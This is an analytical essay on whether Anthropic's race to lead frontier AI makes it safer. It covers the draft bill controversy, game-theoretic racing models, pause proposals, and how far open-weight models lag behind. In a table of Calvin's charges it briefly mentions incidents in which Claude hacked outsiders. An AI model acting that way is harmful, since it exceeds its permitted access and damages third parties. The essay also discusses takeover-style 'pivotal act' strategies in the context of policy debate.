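In October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers, critics began to ask whether the company was using its influence well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already under discussion, and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Hashim wrote that Anthropic had for years justified leading the field partly on the grounds that it would gain influence in Washington and could use it to argue for strong rules.

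Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language, and that some newer ideas were not ready. The company had taken the draft's risk thresholds from California law. He defended a narrow override of state laws in return for a very strong federal standard, and agreed that parts of the text needed work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants, and that this draft lacked a very strong standard.

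Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, also objected, writing on 19 October that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei responded in a long post two days later, according to *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's nine charges and Amodei's answers. The table groups the charges by answer.

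| Calvin's charges against Anthropic | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| It has its own chip design team, has signed computing deals worth $500 billion, lets Claude "lead" 26% of AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing power to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before he called for pacing |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop from its scaling policy, and added a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | The company needed the flexibility |
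| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were due to misconfiguration, and later backed away from the letter. It commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It circulated the draft bill | The company could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei countered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping Mythos from general release between February and June. Its models have biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. He also listed an essay on AI policy, a dispute with the US Department of War, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based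 in China, detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions had significant downsides, but believes that Anthropic had to make several of them because of other considerations, some of which the public could not see.

The sacrifices Amodei lists are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. But Calvin's charges about chips, computing power and automated research concern how fast the company is moving, and neither a gift of stock nor a strict biology filter slows it down. Amodei can call the chips, computing power and automated research ordinary business because his strategy requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, which no company can do without them. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the race faster will see the same spending as the main harm.

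A race to the top also requires rivals to follow, and Amodei's list gives mixed support for that. SB 53 applies to other companies as well as Anthropic. But Constantin reports Amodei saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has been withdrawing its support for export controls. In both cases, competitors moved away from Anthropic's position when doing so gave them a commercial advantage. Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework also raises the possibility that labs that copy the leader will copy it when it weakens its own rules.

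The pressures Amodei describes also depend on companies competing for the same recruits and customers. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A developer in China may learn from Anthropic's published methods, but it has less reason to care why an engineer in San Francisco turns down a job.

### Whether influence requires first place

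"You can't do safety from second place" is a much stronger claim than the one Amodei made a month later. In a footnote to his November essay, he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, but less powerfully.

Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one to superintelligence and a "race to the top" on safety. Rivals have reason to build faster because of Anthropic's models and to take more care because of its safety practices. This could be worthwhile if those practices were enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz considers them "woefully inadequate", so a rival that matched them would still be dangerous and would reach superintelligence sooner. If Anthropic could also influence rivals from second or joint first place, it could have some of the benefit without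 setting the pace.

The concession does weaken the case for leading. Showing that a frontier lab has influence is no longer enough, because a lab close behind has some too. The extra influence from leading has to outweigh the extra acceleration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's influence is worth six months of ordinary safety work if it leads and four if it is a close second. If leading brings dangerous AI forward by four months and following closely brings it forward by one, second place is better, with a net gain of three months against two. But if following closely brings it forward by three months, the net gain from second place falls to one month and leading is better.

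The acceleration from second place might well be that large, since a strong rival close behind gives the leader good reason to hurry. Supporters of leading also argue that the lab in front encounters new dangers first and can warn others. They add that it can delay a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while competitors have nothing as good to offer customers. They also warn that a company aiming for second may end up fifth, with too little revenue to train frontier models and too little respect from other labs to influence them.

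Only some of these reasons for staying near the frontier are also reasons to push it forward. Karnofsky's condition, that a careful lab should release nothing more advanced than others already have, would preserve much of the lab's influence while letting others set the pace of public releases. Anthropic seems to have moved away from this kind of restraint. According to Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable.

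Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He still believes that its leaders are sincere, but he sees their sincerity as part of the problem, because people who think their company will do more good than its competitors can justify compromises on safety as a way to keep it ahead. If Amodei's footnote is right, Anthropic could keep part of its influence even if it fell to second place, so it should sometimes be willing to risk that for the sake of safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the reasons had to be before the company would take that risk.

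## The case that racing for a lead makes the danger worse

Critics of the lead-time argument object to different things. Some think nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists know how to control it. They would want Anthropic to stop even if it were a year ahead and promised to spend that year entirely on safety. Others accept that careful companies may build frontier AI, and object only to the attempt to get ahead. A lab might satisfy them by keeping pace with its rivals, helping to set a common limit on how fast AI is developed, and giving up the lead when safety requires it.

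### Less time for everyone

People often defend racing by comparing AI to an arms race, in which a careful lab that holds back lets a careless one win. Grace tests the comparison with three simple games. Two players each own ten units of wealth and choose whether to build, which costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In what Grace calls the "suicide race", both players lose everything if either of them builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building makes both players lose everything half the time, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. The table shows the average gain or loss for you, then for your rival.

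| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only you | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Both | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, your best choice is to build no matter what your rival does, and in the suicide race it is never to build. In the third game, your best choice is to copy your rival. If your rival builds, you lose six units by building and ten by holding back. If it holds back, you lose one unit by building and nothing by holding back too. Two players who can talk to each other have a good chance of agreeing not to build, because neither gains by breaking the agreement.

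With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never the better choice when it is above 90%. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. For example, she counts extinction as a loss of only ten units, no worse than losing everything to a rival. If it were a loss of a hundred, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. According to Grace, the typical machine learning researcher puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%, so people who agree about the risk could still disagree about whether they are in an arms race.

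The games also assume that a second builder adds no danger. Writing in Time in 2023, Grace listed this added danger among the factors that decide whether racing is worthwhile. Suppose extinction is a loss of 100 units, losing your wealth to a rival is a loss of ten, and a rival that builds alone has a 10% chance of causing extinction. If you stay out, you lose 19 units on average, ten from the risk of extinction and nine from the 90% chance that the rival survives and takes your wealth. If you join, you lose one unit plus the average loss from extinction at the new level of risk. You therefore do better to let the rival win if your entry raises the chance of extinction above 18%.

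Joining the race can raise the risk because it leaves less time for anything that might reduce it. Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could be valuable, because safety researchers would keep working, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion can change fast, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. A lab that makes dangerous AI arrive sooner takes this time from everyone, including people who never agreed to its plan. In *Time* she compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else, Bob, might do so, and because he thinks he would be more careful than Bob.

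Grace also built a more detailed model. In one case, AI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of destroying humanity. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities and is more likely than you to misuse a victory. You have an even chance of finishing first if you do no safety work, and no chance if you do only safety work. Half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival. You do best by working only on safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing. The rival then wins with AI that is halfway to fully safe, whereas if you race, the winner's AI has had no safety work.

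This result depends on the rival using your research. Grace's friends objected that the rival might not use it, and that the rival's values might be worse than yours, so even a small chance of surviving a race would be worth taking. Grace replied that anyone with a vast intelligence at their disposal would probably have a similar chance of creating a good future. She concluded that whether to speed up or slow down depends on many quantities that nobody knows well, so a lab should not assume that racing helps.

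Grace also concedes that faster progress now may not mean less time before dangerous AI arrives. If spending on hardware can grow only at a certain rate, a lab that pushes ahead today may use up progress that would otherwise have come later. Dangerous AI would then arrive at about the same date, and researchers would have had longer to study the systems that came just before it. She thinks this could be true but knows of no decisive analysis.

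A simpler reply from supporters of racing is that rivals will race anyway. Karnofsky thought that one more lab made less difference once ChatGPT had drawn money and talent into the field. But Anthropic is now one of the leaders, and a leader can speed up its rivals in ways that a small newcomer cannot. Zarkesh, a former insider, believes Anthropic has done so significantly by advancing the frontier, helping Chinese developers who distil its models, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

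### If nobody can align it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to building superintelligence at all. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they reject the idea of giving "good guys" the lead because current methods do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Humanity would normally solve such a problem by trial and error, but an error with superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

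They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected the safety manuals for a machine that physicists understood well. AI developers have no such manual, because nobody understands what happens inside their systems well enough to write one. They argue that good intentions do not help a developer who lacks the knowledge to act on them, since an AI does not pick up its preferences from whoever is closest to it.

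If they are right, and researchers cannot make real progress on alignment even with the most advanced model, then k in the break-even sum is close to zero and a lead of any length would gain almost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop the race instead, and they think this might not even be very hard. In their view, the main obstacle is that world leaders have not yet realised how dangerous the race is.

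The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar demand. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop the car. He first compared Amodei's call for pacing to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading the details.

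Amodei argues that the outcome is not fixed and that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but Amodei needs the same to be true of much stronger ones, because Anthropic could not justify its strategy without that belief.

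A better reply requires less optimism. In early 2025, one participant in the online discussion *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* gave about a 5% chance that alignment is hard enough to need a pause of ten to thirty years. The same person guessed that a well-run one-year pause, instead of a token effort at safety, would cut the overall risk from about 40% to 20%. These were "very low confidence numbers", but Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule out this kind of possibility. If a year of careful work can halve the risk, it matters a great deal whether the leading lab would take that year.

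The participant did not expect Anthropic to be able to take it alone. The median guess for its lead was minus three months, so Anthropic would more likely be behind than ahead. Someone can therefore think alignment is not hopeless and still doubt that one company's lead will provide enough time for it.

### When staying ahead becomes a duty

Zarkesh is more concerned with how the strategy affects the people who follow it. If they trust Anthropic more than its competitors, they come to see keeping it ahead as an altruistic duty, and compromising on safety to protect its position can seem responsible.

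The same reasoning affects how Anthropic sees other labs. If OpenAI were just as careful, Anthropic would gain little safety by beating it, and would find it harder to excuse any acceleration it caused along the way. The company therefore has an incentive to distrust its competitors, especially OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees have a personal incentive too, because many see themselves as altruists and would find it painful to learn that their work did harm. Zarkesh found this unsettling, and says he did not recognise how much he had been rationalising until he left and spent three months talking to people elsewhere.

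He connects this distrust to an effect of Anthropic's strategy that he finds more worrying. He thinks the company's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to competitors and to China has made national and international cooperation harder. A lab that races because it cannot rely on others to slow down may therefore help make a joint slowdown less likely.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026) that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety frees it to favour its business aggressively. A critic in *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* pointed out that Anthropic's staff, including those who assess how dangerous its models are, own shares in the company, and that a pause of months or years might ruin it. The critic also thought that a company that only has to be slightly better than its competitors can justify almost any decision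 to keep going, however much harm it does in absolute terms.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks what would happen if everyone reasoned this way. He reduces Alexander's fallback plan to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. He thinks that in practice this is the same plan as that of people who openly want America to dominate. Alexander himself once praised logical argument as a weapon that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing doesn't favor people who are right in this way. OpenAI's founders raced because they distrusted DeepMind, and a lab that was wrong about its own virtue could follow the same rule just as confidently.

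Alexander's supporters can answer that some labs are more careful than others, and that a belief can be convenient and still be true. But Zarkesh's argument gives outsiders a reason to discount what a leading lab says about its rivals. Outsiders can learn more from how the lab responds when a rival takes a step towards cooperation.

OpenAI recently took such a step. It published figures showing how well its models predict text, a closely guarded measure of progress, as a possible basis for a shared speed limit. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would publish theirs. He also acknowledges that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour it out of self-interest. Anthropic could reasonably object on these grounds. He worries that every possible mechanism will have some such flaw, and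 that even Anthropic may not be able to tell whether it is objecting to the flaw or protecting its lead.

Zarkesh does not want Anthropic to close or to stop building AI. He credits it with valuable alignment research, important precedents for transparency and, more recently, real sacrifices such as delaying its next pretraining run. He thinks the company can do a lot of good from where it is now if it stops treating its competitors' bad intentions as the reason it must lead.

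### What a lab owes if it races

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted in November under the name So8res, Soares sets aside his own pessimism and starts from what the leaders of AI companies believe. They acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and say that since they cannot stop the race, they can at least run it more safely than others. Soares is not sure whether this makes it moral to build such a technology, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

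This is a clever way to put the objection because it does not depend on Soares's view of alignment. A lab leader who says that competition leaves no choice has admitted that the competition is the problem, and has money, expertise and the attention of governments to use against it. A lab that uses most of these resources to compete weakens its claim that it has no choice.

Soares thinks Amodei fails this test even in how he talks. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this account almost immediately. An evasive answer does harm even if it breaks no promise, because governments are unlikely to intervene against a danger that the people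 closest to it will not describe plainly.

Amodei has told the public that the race is inevitable, but he has also done a good deal to change the circumstances. He has called for a US law to limit how fast AI companies may let AI improve itself and to pace frontier development more generally. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of his proposals.

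It is less clear that he has done everything in his power. According to Hashim, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than one already under discussion. Häggström finds the company's voluntary steps almost as disappointing, particularly the 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. The waits would then add up to only 84 days.

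Amodei also says that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, for reasons that include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. But few people could do more to make a pause feasible than the head of a leading lab, and politicians may take his word that it is not. Soares's challenge is hardest to answer here, because Amodei can partly influence whether his prediction that nobody will stop comes true.

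### CA23's account of Anthropic's strategy

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* tries to judge the whole plan. CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race ahead and then pause for alignment research. After the pause, it would complete the "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, and stake everything on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would permanently reduce the danger, perhaps by preventing anyone else from building unsafe AI. CA23's interpretation conflicts with Amodei's own description of his aims.

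CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but allows it six defences:

- Making humanity permanently safe from extinction is very hard, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has worked out from beginning to end.
- If the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, the strategy might be the best one available.
- People today are not very moral, which might explain why Anthropic would want power for itself.
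- Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary use than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success helps a company to influence policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Several of these do not require Anthropic to be ahead. A company in second place can sell its models, lobby governments and train a well-behaved assistant. The defence that assumes the risk from misalignment is negligible is also awkward for a company that justifies its existence by taking that risk seriously. The first defence is stronger, because a critic who wants Anthropic to abandon the plan should be able to say what would work better.

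CA23's first objection is to the pause. As things stand, CA23 expects Anthropic to reach the point of pausing with less than a month of lead. In the break-even calculation, if the acceleration is four months, each month of research with the advanced model must be worth five ordinary months when the lead is one month, and nine when the lead is two weeks. A lab that expects AI to do its safety research ten times as fast might still come out ahead, but only if it could trust almost all of that research and started on it the day it paused.

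The length of the lead also depends on who else pauses. In Alexander's version of the plan, the leading companies that care about alignment pause together, and their time runs out when the nearest company outside the group catches up. Anthropic might be three weeks ahead of OpenAI and several months ahead of the best Chinese lab, so if OpenAI joined, the pause could last several months instead of three weeks. The distrust that Zarkesh describes is therefore a problem even for someone who supports racing, because Anthropic's closest rival is also the partner that could add most to its lead.

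### Whether stopping leaves the field to the careless

These critics all have to explain what would happen if a careful lab took their advice and its rivals carried on. Alexander believes that many of them have no answer. He coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies must stop, and their employees resign, whatever anyone else does. His own fallback, if a global pause never comes, depends on having careful people at the frontier, and SURA would have removed them.

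In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that caution costs money. A company has to pay for monitoring and accept delays when a situation looks risky, which it can afford only if it has some market power and a lead over the companies behind it. If the leaders paused, he argues, the laggards would catch up and competition would push everyone towards riskier choices. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason to fear a race than the people he criticises.

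Alexander's argument depends on how much a careful lab improves the odds by leading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, and humanity survives 90% of the time if it happens. Without a pause, humanity survives 40% of the time if a careful lab leads and 20% if only careless ones remain. With the careful lab leading, the overall chance of survival is 50%. If that lab stops to raise awareness, it has to increase the chance of a pause from 20% to about 43% to do as well. But if having a careful leader raises survival without a pause only to 25%, an increase from 20% to about 26% is enough. It is therefore reasonable for people to favour stopping if they think alignment is nearly hopeless, and to oppose it if they think a careful lab could manage it.

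Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts part of Alexander's argument. He is very unsure how hard alignment will be, and he says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably will not happen and that many of the good outcomes lie in worlds without one. But he denies that people have to choose between seeking a pause and preserving the chance of a good outcome without one. He expects reasonable calls to stop, and resignations by people who explain their reasons, to make a global pause more likely without necessarily ruining that fallback. He also thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should need a very good reason to continue.

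AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander is attacking the weakest kind of pause. He proposes that a frontier lab announce that it has stopped capabilities research, or at least frontier training runs, and invite others to join. The lab would move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would start training again if its rivals did not follow. It could define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is far easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company.

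This addresses much of the worry about careless labs, because the careful one would give up only the time it spent waiting. Irving doubts that it would be safer for a lab to promise to pause if others do, because it would then have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really committed themselves, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Under his own plan, the lab would also have to judge before resuming whether its rivals had followed, but by then it would already have paused.

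How much a lab risks by trying depends on its lead. Alder, the invented lab with a four-month lead, could wait two months for Birch to respond and still be two months ahead. A lab with a lead of less than a month, which is what CA23 predicts for Anthropic, would probably lose first place before it learned whether its rival would respond. But it would lose little, because a lead that short would have allowed only a few weeks of safety work.

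## The case for open release, and what it does to a lead

Alexander and most of his critics argue about which lab should be ahead and what it should do with its lead. Many supporters of open release think no company should be far ahead. They reason that if powerful AI gives its owner power over everyone else, a long lead is dangerous even when a careful company holds it, and that publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to prevent such a lead.

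### Who gets to use the best models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen, which could use it to look for software flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report for Anthropic that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A supporter of open release can welcome this result and still ask why one company decided who counted as a defender.

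*How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responds to Amodei's call in September to slow frontier development. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the leading firms wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University expected compulsory tests and audits to slow smaller competitors more than the leaders. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said that open-weight models challenge a few US firms' control over technology and prices.

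Some Americans agree. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the slowdown proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves. According to Global Times, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible US restrictions on Chinese open models. Many of them have a practical reason, since these models are cheap. All these speakers have interests of their own, and so does Anthropic, because a safety rule that protects the public can also protect the market leader.

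Open release has not ended the leaders' advantage. Open weights give everyone capabilities that are some months old, but only the few companies that can afford to develop the newest capabilities have them. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier, and thought open models would ease worries about monopoly but add safety risks.

The other argument for open release is that it helps safety research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both open and closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that some safety research, including work by AISI staff, requires a model's weights. Researchers who have the weights can trace how a model arrives at an answer, or retrain a copy to see whether a safeguard survives. Users can also run the model privately and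 keep a version that the developer cannot alter or withdraw.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, whether openness would help or harm the world in the long run. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practical. Publishing weights is different, because it gives people a finished model without necessarily revealing how to build the next one, but much of his reasoning applies to both.

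He judged openness by its effect on the control problem, which is much the same as alignment, and on the political problem of getting those who control AI to use it for the common good.

Bostrom argued that publishing software or ideas spreads current techniques quickly, because any number of people can use them. It is less clear whether publishing also speeds up research. Companies invest partly because they hope to be the only ones with a new idea, so a rule forcing them to publish might reduce investment. A single developer that chose to publish would more plausibly speed up progress. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare, and safety research would gain relatively little from the openness because researchers already share much of it. But Bostrom expected the effect on speed to be modest.

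He was more worried about the gap between first and second. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can stay close to the leader. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test, and nobody can start until the rest of the AI works. A leader with rivals close behind would lose its place by doing this work. The larger the group of near-equals, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for them all to agree not to. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a model worse, because a developer cannot easily accept a safe system that runs a hundred times slower if a rival with an unsafe one is about to overtake it.

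Openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the future. Bostrom quotes Musk, who explained OpenAI's purpose by saying that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom saw the appeal of this but thought that spreading power could also prevent the world from coordinating. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, every additional owner increases the chance that somebody will use it.

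He also did not expect many AI systems to reliably keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might share a flaw and fail together. Developers have derived 113,000 models from Alibaba's open Qwen series, according to Global Times. That figure shows how much can depend on one family of designs, but it does not show that such a failure is likely.

Openness also brings in outside researchers, which Bostrom saw as a clear benefit because they may be less biased than developers and care more about the public good. Developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because tests quickly expose exaggerated abilities. He therefore favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, but was wary of publishing code and science close to the arrival of advanced AI. A developer could start open and close later, but Bostrom noted that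 if a company can stop publishing when its models become powerful, its earlier openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits.

Recent experience supports this last point. Meta made its Llama 2 models free in 2023, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026 as available only through an API. The same is true of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Bostrom's concern about investment has had less support so far. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet investors valued it at about $65 billion by July 2026. However, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will soon have trouble raising money.

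### How far open models trail

How much of a lead an open release destroys depends on who publishes. Alder, the invented lab from earlier, finishes a model in January that Birch would match in May. If Alder publishes its weights at once, Birch can abandon its own version and start on the next model in January. Birch might then finish that model in July, at the same time as Alder, although Alder would keep some advantage if the weights did not reveal its data and training methods.

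Now suppose a third lab, six months behind Alder, publishes its model instead. Alder's lead over Birch does not change, because by July Birch already has a model at least as good. But from July anyone can run a model as good as Alder's from January, including people neither company would accept as customers. Most of today's strongest open models resemble this case, so their lag behind closed models limits how long the leaders can keep a capability to themselves.

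CAISI measures the lag with a method borrowed from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates each model's ability from its results on many benchmarks, then looks for the date when a US model first had the same ability. In May 2026, it put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 had roughly three times the odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about three-quarters of the time.

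On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open model was an average of four months behind the leading model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled results and counted the open model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons.

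AISI concentrates on cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on whole networks, then looked for earlier closed models with similar results. In October, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. The most recent estimate, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

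| Source | Date of estimate | Open models | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available each day | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
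| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot | Overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | Overall | 177 days |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. On a public mathematics test, it beat Opus 4.6, 97% to 92%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it lost, 44% to 60%. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to public ones.

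Researchers also define "catching up" differently. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rises from four months to six if an open model has to score higher than the closed one, rather than be statistically hard to tell apart from it. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December.

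Open models may also trail further in some skills than in others. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In the longer attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

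A model's lag in months is a poor guide to what it can be used for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, a fairly small difference. Open models became much more useful mainly because the whole field advanced.

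It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the cyber lag had fallen from between six and ten months during most of 2025, while Epoch AI's overall average rose slightly, from three months to four. The private tests and long tasks, which suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months, are the better guide for the lead-time argument, because a lab that pauses needs to know when others will be able to do something dangerous.

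Even this probably understates the leaders' lead, because all these estimates leave out unreleased models. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos Preview in cyber skills. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months earlier, but its own staff had been using it for more than five months.

The six months of safety work in Bostrom's example would therefore just about fit into the lead over open models if those were the only competition. In practice, a closed rival would probably catch up sooner. But if all the leading closed labs paused together, as in Alexander's version of the plan, open-weight developers could be the ones who ended the pause.

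### What distillation adds

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way for followers to stay close. The stronger model's developer has already paid to find out how to get good answers, and the follower gets examples of those answers for the price of using the model. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that Alpaca, an early open model, was trained on the outputs of closed models.

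US companies treat distillation as a serious threat. In the September essay that Global Times attacks, Amodei asked for stronger measures against it and continued limits on chip exports to China. He and Zarkesh, who shares the concern about Chinese developers, know more than outsiders about who queries Claude, but their statements do not show how many months distillation saves. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the threat, since a competitor that copies is easier to restrict than one that does good research.

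Epoch AI's figures show that followers can catch up using far less computing power than the leader. Training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later with almost the same score, and its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as much. Distillation could account for some of the difference, but so could better training methods or published research, and the GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

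GLM-5.3 is just as hard to interpret. Few outsiders could query Mythos before its general release in June, which left Z.ai little time to learn from it before August. But GPT-5.5 had been on sale since April, and AISI ranked that model with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, or developed the ability without copying either model.

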